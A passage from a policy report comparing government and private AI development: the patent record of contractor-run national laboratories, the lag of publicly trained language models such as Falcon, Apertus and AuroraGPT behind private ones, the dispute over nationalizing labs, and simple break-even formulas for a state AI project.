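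The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, even though their inflation-adjusted research budgets shrank. They began the period with far fewer patents per research dollar than universities and ended it with about as many. Other inventors cited the laboratories' patents as often as before, or slightly more, while the quality of university patents, as measured by citations, fell.

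Jaffe and Lerner conclude that contractor-operated laboratories are more credible than their critics had claimed. Laboratories that focused on a few fields did better, as did those run by universities. However, scientists may just have patented more of what they were already inventing. Patents also don't reflect most of the work of a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Jaffe and Lerner also compare the laboratories with universities, which do more basic research, rather than with companies.

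According to the study, the founders of the contractor model also hoped to protect laboratories from politics and civil-service rules. But a series of official reviews found that the laboratories never became politically independent and that the department restricted them with extensive regulations. For example, an agreement to do joint research with a company had to pass reviews at the laboratory and at headquarters before contract negotiations could begin. Other agencies signed such agreements much faster. A state AI laboratory run by a contractor might gradually lose the freedom it started with.

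Some evidence also exists on companies that do research for the government. In *The Impact of Federal R&D Contracts on Firms' R&D Productivity*, Knott, Josephson and Lee (2025) followed publicly traded American companies from 2001. They measured research productivity as the rise in a company's stock when it received patents, divided by its research spending. This measure increased after a company won its first federal research contract, and the gain grew for about 15 years.

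Productivity fell as the federal share of a company's research rose, so the gain did not come from doing more government work. Knott and colleagues suggest that contracts help by pushing companies to work on new problems, though their main support for this is one interview with a research manager. They also cite an older study by the economist Zvi Griliches, who found that federally funded research in companies was much less productive than research the companies paid for themselves. These results give some support to contracts with private labs, but none to having the government take over a lab's whole research program.

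### Why public and private laboratories are hard to compare

Public and private laboratories usually work on different problems. Companies prefer research they can sell within a few years, while governments often pay for work that has no customer or may take decades. The American government has spent an average of 0.23 percent of national income on basic research since the war, compared with 0.14 percent for business. Business has spent more on developing products, at 0.97 percent compared with the government's 0.61 percent.

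This difference can make equally good laboratories look unequal. Suppose public and private laboratories both succeed in 60 percent of easy projects and 20 percent of hard ones. If four-fifths of a public laboratory's projects are hard, it will succeed 28 percent of the time. A private laboratory with the opposite mix will succeed 52 percent. An observer who saw only the totals would conclude that the private laboratory was almost twice as good.

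An estimate of the average return on all research in an economy cannot show whether the government's part does better or worse than the rest, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Studies of single programs have the opposite weakness, because one program may not be typical. The ARPA-E studies, for instance, cover a small number of start-ups.

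A fair test of speed would time many public and private laboratories working on the same problem with the same knowledge and money. The genome race came closer to this than almost any other case, but it had only two competitors, and one used the other's data. AI allows better comparisons in one respect, because researchers can give public and private models the same tests and compare how much computing power each used.

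## Large language models trained by public institutions

The most direct evidence about how a state AI laboratory would perform comes from public institutions that have trained large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Institutes in China, Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and the United States have done so since 2021. None of their models clearly matched the best private models of the time, and they lagged by a few months to several years.

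| Model | Sponsor | People | Computing power | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | About 100 researchers | Not fully disclosed | Project began in October 2020 | 1.75 trillion parameters, June 2021 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 14 authors on the main paper | 384 rented chips, later up to 4,096 | First large model announced in March 2023 | 40 billion parameters, May 2023; 180 billion, September 2023 |
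| Apertus | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center | Core team of 17, about 70 other contributors | Up to 4,096 chips | Release in late summer 2025 | 70 billion parameters, September 2025 |
| AuroraGPT | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | Eight working groups | Mostly 64 to 520 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes | Up to 1 trillion parameters, last phase in 2025 and 2026 | 7 billion parameters, in use by September 2025 |

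*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, counts work by public institutes and universities as government building if the state keeps strategic control of the model. All four projects are borderline under the stricter definition of a government-run project, because the scientists made most of the technical decisions.

### Why Wu Dao and Falcon fell back

The Beijing academy is a nonprofit institute backed by the city and the national science ministry. Its Wu Dao 2.0 model had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but this exaggerates the difference between them. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for each token, while Wu Dao, a mixture-of-experts model, used only a fraction.

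The academy reported matching or beating the best published results on nine tests. It compared its work with GPT-3 on text and with OpenAI's CLIP on images. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the full model because the academy released only smaller, related models.

In 2021 a well-funded group could build a model close to the frontier by following published work. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long paper in 2020, and Google had published its mixture-of-experts methods. The leading labs later disclosed much less about how they trained their models and spent far more on each one.

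Some of the people behind Wu Dao had more success at companies. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, had co-founded Zhipu AI, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is one of the two open-weight models that the British AI Security Institute found to be only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The academy turned to smaller models and software tools. US export controls have limited China's access to the best chips since 2022, but the controls apply to the companies too, so they can't explain why the academy fell behind. The companies could raise private money and offer their staff shares.

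Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which rented its chips from Amazon and so did not have to build a data center. Its 40-billion-parameter model, Falcon-40B, took about two months to train and briefly led a popular ranking of open models. The institute released Falcon-180B in September 2023, six months after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4.

A common rule puts the computation needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. Falcon-180B, with 3.5 trillion tokens, therefore needed about

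6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meta's Llama 2, released two months before Falcon-180B, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. It needed less than a quarter as much computation and scored within two points of Falcon-180B on a standard test. The institute had the money to get near the frontier but used its chips much less efficiently than Meta did. Three researchers who co-wrote the main Falcon paper left in 2023 to start a company, and none of the Falcon models released over the next two years had more than 34 billion parameters.

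### Apertus and its data rules

Swiss researchers set out to build a model that anyone could inspect and lawfully reuse. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal technical universities, said in July 2025 that they would release the model in late summer, and they released it on September 2 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*).

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team removed web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training by January 2025, even from copies made before the owners objected. They also left some tokens out of the training signal to keep the model from memorizing long passages. They published their code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model.

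According to Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. The first version handled only text. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported on July 29, 2026, that version 1.5 can also work with images and audio.

### AuroraGPT's shrinking plan

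In May 2023 Argonne, a contractor-operated laboratory, joined Intel and other partners in announcing plans for scientific models with up to a trillion parameters. They planned to use Argonne's new supercomputer, Aurora, which was due to start that year, according to AI Business' *Intel, HPE to Develop Generative AI Models*. Aurora did not open fully to researchers until January 2025.

*AuroraGPT* (Foster, 2024) set out a series of models with 7 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and a trillion parameters. By July 2024, the first step was three models with 7 billion parameters each, according to Thompson, who tracks language models. A December 2025 presentation, also titled *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), showed a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion.

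A shortage of chips does not explain why the models stayed small. Aurora has 63,744 graphics chips. Foster's slides assumed that a training run could reach about 40 percent of the chips' measured peak, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, the whole machine could train the 7-billion-parameter model in under three hours, while the 64 nodes Argonne used would take about 18 days. Even a model the size of Apertus would take only about eight days to train on the full machine.

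Using all of Aurora for a language model was much harder in practice. Foreman lists new chips that standard AI software did not fully support, an unreliable network, and a file system that other users' work could disrupt. Argonne staff did run a weather model on nearly the whole machine in 2025, so the hardware could handle AI at that scale, at least for a while. But Aurora also had to serve hundreds of other scientists. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes the language model as a project paid for from the laboratory's internal research fund.

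Argonne called it a ["pilot project"] meant to develop methods as well as models, so its small size is only partly a failure. By September 2025, however, the laboratory's users could choose from about 30 models, including a Meta model with 405 billion parameters.

### Estimating the lag

One way to measure a lag is to ask when a private company first announced an equally good model. The lag is

*L* = *t* − *T*(*s*),

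where *t* is the public model's release date, *s* is its test score and *T*(*s*) is the date when a private model first scored at least *s*. The estimates below use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. The best private scores rose from 44 percent for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 60 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021. Google's PaLM reached 69.3 in April 2022 and its Flan-PaLM 75 that October. GPT-4 scored 86 in March 2023.

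| Public model | Score | Private match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Academy's own comparisons | GPT-3 for text, CLIP for images | 12 for text, 5 for images |
| Falcon-40B | About 57 | Gopher | 17 |
| Falcon-180B | About 70.6 | Flan-PaLM | 11 |
| Apertus 70B | About 70 | Flan-PaLM | 34 |
| AuroraGPT 7B | Perhaps 45 to 55 | Gopher | 45 |

The AuroraGPT row is a guess based on models of similar size and training data, because Argonne's 2025 presentations did not include an MMLU score. The Wu Dao figures are upper limits if the academy's claims of beating GPT-3 and CLIP were correct.

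Small choices about which earlier model to measure from can change the other lags by months. PaLM scored only about a point below Falcon-180B and Apertus, and counting it as a match raises their lags to 17 and 41 months. But the public could not use PaLM when Google announced it. Measuring from the first version of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and scored 70, gives lags of 9 and 33 months.

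The scores are also unreliable. In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face found that an earlier Meta model scored either 49 or 64 on MMLU, depending on which program marked the test. The lower figure had helped put Falcon-40B at the top of the ranking.

Apertus would look better on multilingual tests, where Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it beat other fully open models and some models whose makers keep their training data secret. It would look worse on newer abilities such as step-by-step reasoning, which version 1.5 added about 22 months after OpenAI introduced it in o1. A lag of two to three and a half years therefore seems reasonable for Apertus, but a more exact figure would be misleading.

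### Money, staff, public aims and administration

Falcon is the clearest evidence that money matters. In less than four months, the institute cut its lag from 17 months to 11 by training Falcon-180B with about 16 times as much computation as Falcon-40B. The Swiss researchers had no comparable way to catch up. They used at most 4,096 chips for Apertus, while xAI had installed 100,000 of the same generation in one Memphis building a year before Apertus came out. In the United States, a 2024 Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for AI work at the Energy Department, but Congress did not pass it.

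But computing power is only part of the explanation. In April 2024, Meta released a Llama 3 model with the same number of parameters as Apertus and about as many training tokens, so training the two took roughly equal computation. Meta's model scored about 80 percent on MMLU, ten points more than Apertus, and came out 17 months earlier.

Public aims probably explain some of that gap. About 40 percent of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English, compared with about 5 percent for Llama 3. This left Apertus with roughly 9 trillion tokens of English and computer code, while Llama 3 had about 14 trillion. Respecting opt-outs seems to have contributed less. In a related experiment that Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite, doing so had almost no effect on general knowledge, though it hurt performance in specialized fields such as biomedicine.

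Skill and experience probably explain much of the remaining gap, including in the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions. Llama 2's efficiency compared with Falcon's also suggests this. Public institutes can train good researchers, but companies that pay several times as much can hire them away.

The projects differed most in their administration. The Swiss team met its deadline, and the Abu Dhabi institute got its computers quickly by renting them. The Argonne laboratory had committed to Intel's chips years before it planned a large language model, and its machine arrived late. Intel, a private company, caused much of the delay, but a lab that rented computers could have switched suppliers.

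### The Genesis open-model effort

The Energy Department has since given more of the work to companies. On July 22, 2026, it announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research, with Arcee AI, a small American company. Arcee AI reported in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it had already secured the computing power.

According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee prepares the data, trains and releases the model, and builds the software around it. Government laboratories supply scientific material, choose realistic tasks and check the results. The project is not government-run, since the company controls the staff and computers.

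Arcee built Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion of them for each token (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The company says it reached that size within six months. Argonne took much longer to produce a 7-billion-parameter model, although Arcee started later and could learn from more published work.

The department opened the program to outside contributors on August 7, and its website listed Arcee as the only partner (Department of Energy, 2026). Universities and companies can offer data, tests or models. Each offer of data has to pass five reviews, on matters such as scientific value and legal rights, but the first contributors had only two weeks between the application deadline and delivery. The announcements did not give a release date for the model.

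The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories want open-weight models partly because they can run them on their own computers and keep the same version for years. The rest of the Genesis Mission depends more directly on leading companies. The department's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet, describes AI agents "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". OpenAI and xAI have signed collaboration agreements, and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, another maker of open models, would supply the national laboratories.

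The Department of Energy still intends to train large models. Its *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* lists plans to support training scientific models with up to a trillion parameters, the size Argonne announced in 2023.

It is unclear how much new money is behind the Genesis Mission. Lockwood, the former national laboratory specialist, argues that the department mostly relabeled existing research budgets, including $320 million in December 2025 and $293 million in March 2026. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, credited a 2025 tax law for the December investments and has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds.

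### The dispute over publicly built AI

In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, proposed that the federal government build its own AI, including data centers and models. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood replied that trying to match the largest companies was "not tractable, full stop".

Lockwood's main objection is that the government would have to pay leading researchers more than the president earns, and that many would still dislike working in an organization that moves by consensus and rarely removes weak performers. Lockwood also asks what would happen to a data center full of expensive chips when Congress failed to pass a budget. Lockwood argues that the government innovates best where companies see no profit, as with the Moon landings, whereas AI is already part of profitable products.

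Lockwood works in the AI industry and argues from experience rather than data. Still, Falcon, Apertus and AuroraGPT all lagged behind the frontier, which supports the claim that public institutions struggle to keep up with it. Lockwood also challenged government laboratories to train a trillion-parameter model entirely on one of their supercomputers. Apertus, a model about one-fourteenth that size, partly met this challenge a year later.

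The Vanderbilt authors wrote that public AI would "complement" private AI and provide public goods that companies neglect. Lu and colleagues, who include a leader of the Apertus project, similarly expect governments to buy commercial models for ordinary tasks and build their own where they need control or better support for local languages. By this standard, a three-year lag is not a failure. Lockwood answers that complementing private labs is hard to distinguish from competing with them "poorly", because both need the same researchers.

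Apertus is a good counterexample to part of Lockwood's answer, since no leading company has published a model with comparable openness and language coverage. But the Vanderbilt paper also called for public researchers to build frontier models for safety testing. A model three years behind can still be useful to speakers of Romansh, a Swiss minority language, but researchers could not use it to study dangers that appear only in the newest systems.

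## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Public institutions that trained language models fell behind private labs, but some of the other state projects moved very quickly. The table compares all ten cases. The Super Collider and the Space Launch System have separate rows, as do Strategic Computing and Operation Warp Speed, because the projects in each pair ended so differently. "Private rival" means a company outside the project that was trying to do much the same thing.

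| Project | Who did the technical work | Rules waived | Fixed goal | Private rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Universities and companies | Bidding, open budgets, normal supply priorities | Yes | No | Bomb tested in 35 months |
| Super Collider | Contractor-operated laboratory | None | Yes | No | Cancelled after more than $2 billion |
| Space Launch System | Companies | Competition for main contracts | Yes | Yes | First flight about six years late |
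| Energy Department loans | Borrowers | None | No | No | No new loans for over two years |
| JEDI | Cloud companies | None | No | No | Usable contract after 63 months |
| AI institutes | Civil servants | Some pay and hiring rules | No | No | Over 100 technical staff in Britain, no permanent head in the US |
| Models on classified networks | Companies and national laboratories | None | Yes | No | 13.5 months for an early model, five weeks for a later one |
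| Data centers on federal land | Private developers | None | Yes | Yes | No foundations at the largest site by November 2026 |
| Strategic Computing | Universities and companies | Some, until 1984 | No | No | No general machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed | Companies | Most procurement rules, for many awards | Yes | No | First vaccine authorized in 210 days |
| Human Genome Project | Mostly universities | None | Yes | Yes | Finished two years early |
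| Public language models | Public institutes, universities and a national laboratory | None | No | Yes | Months to years behind |

### Which features go with speed

The three projects that reached a difficult goal quickly (the Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed and the Human Genome Project) all had a fixed goal. The Super Collider and the Space Launch System also had fixed goals, so a fixed goal is not enough. It may not be necessary either. Seven of the 12 projects had one, so three projects drawn at random from the table would all have fixed goals about 16 percent of the time.

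A fixed goal probably still helps. Managers who know what they are building can order equipment early, work on several parts at once, and tell Congress when the spending will end.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the Manhattan Project as a model because it served a single use, whereas they expect AGI to be useful in many fields. They prefer the Apollo program, which cost a similar share of national income. But Apollo's goal was as definite as building the bomb. Their own program has seven parts, including AI education, new power plants and diplomacy with China, and most have no obvious end point, so Apollo's speed is weak evidence for their plan.

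Waivers of ordinary government rules are less consistently linked to speed. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed were exempt from many of these rules, but the Human Genome Project finished early without such waivers. NASA awarded the Space Launch System's main contracts without competition, and the rocket was still years late. Waivers can help a project start sooner, but they cannot fix a poor design or make up for missing science.

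Yearly budgets did little visible harm to the genome project, perhaps because it cost only about $230 million a year on average. A frontier AI laboratory would cost far more and be a much bigger target for cuts.

Civil servants did most of the technical work in only one case, the AI institutes. The American center has published several evaluations of Chinese models despite losing its leaders, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Because the institutes only test models, the sample provides almost no evidence of how well a civil-service agency would build frontier AI.

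Only four of the projects had a private rival. The genome project kept pace with its rival, which used the project's data. The other three fell behind theirs, although the developers on federal land also had power and cleanup problems that had little to do with government management.

The state of the science probably matters as much as any factor in the table. It was advanced enough for the bomb and the vaccines, but not for Strategic Computing.

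We cannot separate these explanations with only twelve projects, because the features occurred together. The Manhattan Project, for example, had a war, plentiful money, broad waivers and mature physics. The sample is also hand-picked. Each case illustrates a particular constraint, and constraints are easiest to see when a project goes wrong, so failures are probably overrepresented. The sample does not show how often private projects of similar difficulty fail.

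### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the labs might have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and that the researchers would not necessarily work for the government.

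Aschenbrenner's main reasons for government-run AI development are security, safety and the need for a lawful chain of command. He does not claim that officials work faster than companies. He expects the US government to be late and clumsy at first, as it was with the atomic bomb. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months.

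But he also thinks governments can change pace abruptly. In early 2020, Congress went from apparent indifference about COVID-19 to spending more than 10 percent of national income within weeks.

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed support this point about money and priorities. They support the Boeing model less, since both relied on officials who could quickly move contractors and supplies. Boeing's work on the abandoned upper stage of the Space Launch System is not encouraging either.

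It is too early to judge the forecast's timing. By December 2026 the government had gained a large say over when companies released models, but no labs had merged. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects government control to grow in stages, starting with access to information, then a say over risky releases, then classified development and priority access to hardware. It considers a full takeover likely only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. *Soft Nationalization* also considers a single government project legally, politically and practically unlikely, partly because private investors have put more than $1 trillion into the industry.

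The events of 2026 fit these two accounts better than they fit a merger. But Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI's power to come first, and a bad enough scare could still produce the project he described.

### The doubts in the Gladstone report

Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. They concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, security and large infrastructure.

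Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some who worked in government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day. They thought frontier AI moved too fast and required managers to commit people and money quickly, on their own judgment. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to general supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and leave the technical work to the labs.

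Harris and Harris chose the people whose opinions they report, and they do not say how many held each view. The Energy Department's record with the Super Collider, its loan office and AuroraGPT gives the doubters some support. But the department was more successful in the Human Genome Project, where most laboratories managed themselves and its role resembled the one Harris and Harris recommend. The Super Collider also had an outside operator, so this arrangement does not guarantee success.

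Money would be another problem. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending at $300 billion for 2025, almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary budget. They suggest that private investors keep paying for most of the work in return for profits from models that are safe to sell. Under their proposal, Congress would pay for security and oversight with "no-year" money, which does not expire.

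Private money would protect the project from a hostile vote in Congress better than no-year money, which did not stop Congress from cancelling the Super Collider. But investors who supplied most of the money would expect a say in what the project built, which could weaken the state's control.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having several AGI projects with having a single one, which the government would have to help create but might not run. They find it unclear whether a single project would make American AI development faster or slower. It could pool the labs' computers, but it would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams might produce fewer new ideas.

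China might respond by centralizing its own AI work or trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralization, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Some readers expected a larger slowdown. One called a massive slowdown the most important consideration and gave nuclear fusion as an example. In this reader's account, many small teams were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government money, and progress then became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion may have had to wait for better magnets and other materials. Neither offered evidence that could settle whether funding or materials held fusion back.

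The first reader thought a slowdown might be good because it would leave more time for safety research. Davidson answered that slowing everything down through bureaucracy would also make the project less competent, including at reducing the risks.

A third reader made a better argument for a slowdown. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and software, so labs with the same computers can progress at very different rates. Today the frontier moves at the pace of the best-run lab, whereas a single project's pace would depend on how well that one project was managed. One of the two authors tentatively agreed that centralization was more likely to slow progress.

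If the speeds of well-funded labs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the average, the fastest of four labs would be about 21 percent faster than average. A single project with average management would therefore work at about 83 percent of the leader's speed. The 20 percent figure is an assumption, but some loss of speed is likely whenever one organization replaces several competitors.

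### A break-even model

The formula given earlier shows when a state project catches up. A related one shows whether it reaches a particular goal first. Suppose private labs need *T* months to build a model with some chosen ability. A state project with the same initial knowledge needs *S* months to start and then works at *r* times the private rate. It finishes after

*S* + *T*/*r*

months. To finish before the private labs, it needs

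*r* > *T*/(*T* − *S*).

If private labs need 36 months (*T*) and the state project starts 12 months late (*S*), the state project must work more than 1.5 times as fast as the labs (*r* > 1.5) to finish first. At *r* = 0.8, it finishes after 12 + 45 = 57 months, 21 months after the labs. The table shows other starting delays, with *T* still at 36.

| Months to start | Rate needed to win | Result at *r* = 0.8 | Result at *r* = 1.25 |
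|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 11 months late | 5 months early |
| 12 | 1.50 | 21 months late | 5 months late |
| 17 | 1.89 | 26 months late | 10 months late |
| 24 | 3.00 | 33 months late | 17 months late |

The 17-month row matches the length of the competition that replaced JEDI. A new laboratory would also need clearances, which recently took about eight months at the top-secret level, and a site, which would take at least 18 months under the Energy Department's plan for Idaho. If the project ran the competition, clearances and site work at once, it could start after 18 months and would need an *r* above 2. If it did them one after another, it would start after 43 months, after the private labs had finished. Overlapping these steps, as the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed did with theirs, could matter more than speeding up any one of them.

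The model favors the state in one respect, because a new laboratory would probably begin behind the leading companies. If the laboratory first had to catch up on another 12 months of private work, *r* would have to exceed 2 even with a 12-month start.

None of the cases shows a state project working 1.5 times as fast as a capable private rival. The genome project and Celera did most of their sequencing in about the same time, which suggests an *r* near 1. Falcon-180B and Apertus used computing power less efficiently than Meta's models. Lower efficiency doesn't necessarily mean lower speed, but it gives no reason to expect an *r* above 1.

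A government could still have advantages that these projects lacked. Pooled computing power might raise *r*, as might first claim on chips and electricity.

### Taking over existing labs

A takeover could cut *S* to a month or two, because the staff and computers would already be in place. But people might resign or work less hard, which would lower *r*, here the labs' pace after the takeover relative to their pace had they stayed private.

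With a two-month interruption, *r* would have to exceed only 1.06 for a takeover to reach the goal sooner. Even if it slowed the labs, a takeover might be quicker than starting a new laboratory. The new laboratory in the example above, with a 12-month start and an *r* of 0.8, finishes after 57 months. A taken-over lab would finish sooner if it kept more than about 65 percent of its old speed.

It is hard to say whether a frontier lab would stay at the frontier under government control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the government forcing a company to retrain a model. In this scenario, staff stop working late and start writing documents to protect themselves, so the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, teams have to reorganize, and investors become nervous.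 By the time the government gains control of the company, it is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard calls this a thought experiment, but parts of it are plausible. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can move to a rival, and many are rich enough to quit. Much of what they know about training models is not written down, so the government could not seize it. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still had not regained a place among the leaders. Keeping a good team together under a new owner may be just as hard as building one by hiring.

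Events since then have been less dramatic than the scenario. Anthropic kept releasing models and went public in 2026 despite the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June export controls, which suggests that a frontier lab can survive considerable pressure. However, the government did not take over Anthropic's management or force it to train a model, the two steps jhallard thinks would do the most damage.

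Not everyone in the industry would resist. In March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But researchers could still leave even if their chief executive approved.

None of the ten cases involved taking over a working private research company, so they provide little evidence of how many people would resign in such a takeover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats how a national project would bring in other developers as an unsolved question. China's government has much more power over companies than the American government does, but The Cairo Review argues that it prefers steering its labs to nationalizing them, because a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to computers.

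Lawsuits could also delay a takeover. If a judge stopped the government from directing the labs while a case continued, *S* would no longer be two months.

The government could instead leave the companies alone but take most of the computing power they need, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes. This would lengthen *T* for the private labs. A slow state project could then beat the other US labs without reaching the goal any sooner, and foreign labs would have more time to catch up.

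### When AI does much of the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. In February 2025, employees of frontier labs told Harris and Harris that AI already wrote as much as half of their lab's code, and they expected it to write 75 percent by the end of that year. Leading labs now use AI to write most of their code and to do a growing share of their research.

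Automation makes it less important to have a large staff and more important to have many computers. One way to see this is to write the state project's relative speed as

*r* = *c*ᵃ × *h*¹⁻ᵃ.

Here *c* is the state's computing power and *h* its skilled staff, each as a multiple of a private lab's. The exponent *a* measures how much progress depends on computing power, and it rises as AI does more of the research. If the state has twice the computing power but only a quarter of the skilled staff, *r* is about 0.57 when *a* is 0.4 and about 1.32 when *a* is 0.8.

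Conversely, for a state laboratory with equal staff but half the computers, *r* would fall from about 0.76 to 0.57 as *a* rose from 0.4 to 0.8. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has reliable values for *a*.

Pay would matter less overall because the laboratory would need fewer people. Lockwood argues in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the government cannot "invest" its way out of its shortage of skilled staff. Automation might let it do so, by buying computers to replace some of the people it cannot hire. But the few researchers whose judgment AI could not replace would be even more valuable to private labs, so the federal pay ceiling would be a bigger obstacle to hiring them. A special pay law for a few dozen people could solve much of this problem.

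Clearances would also become less of a burden if a laboratory needed 100 people instead of 1,000, but the rules for isolated networks could become a bigger one. If AI agents finished an experiment in an hour, a one-day wait for a file transfer would take up 96 percent of the total time, compared with a third for a two-day experiment. To avoid that wait, the laboratory would have to let agents bring in software without a person approving each transfer, which security officers would have good reason to resist.

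Purchasing rules, permits and yearly budgets would matter more for an automated laboratory because they determine how many computers it has and when it can switch them on. Governments have moved quickly in these areas when they waived rules or used priority powers, as in the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed. A determined government might therefore find an automated laboratory easier to build than one that needs thousands of scientists.

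A state laboratory would depend on its competitors' models to do the research, and those competitors could refuse to supply them. According to jhallard, reports suggested that staff at xAI used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. If the laboratory had to use weaker models, its research could be slower even with more computers.

Automation could also make a late start a bigger disadvantage. If it cut the private labs' time to the goal from 36 months to 18, a state project that took 12 months to start would need an *r* above 3 instead of 1.5. If the private labs needed only 12 months, the state project could not win at any speed.

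In a takeover, by contrast, automation reduces the main risk, which is that researchers resign. jhallard argues that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but that one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government might therefore do better to wait until resignations matter less. But nobody knows whether the last 50 or so researchers can be replaced, and a government that waited too long might take control only after the private labs had reached the goal.
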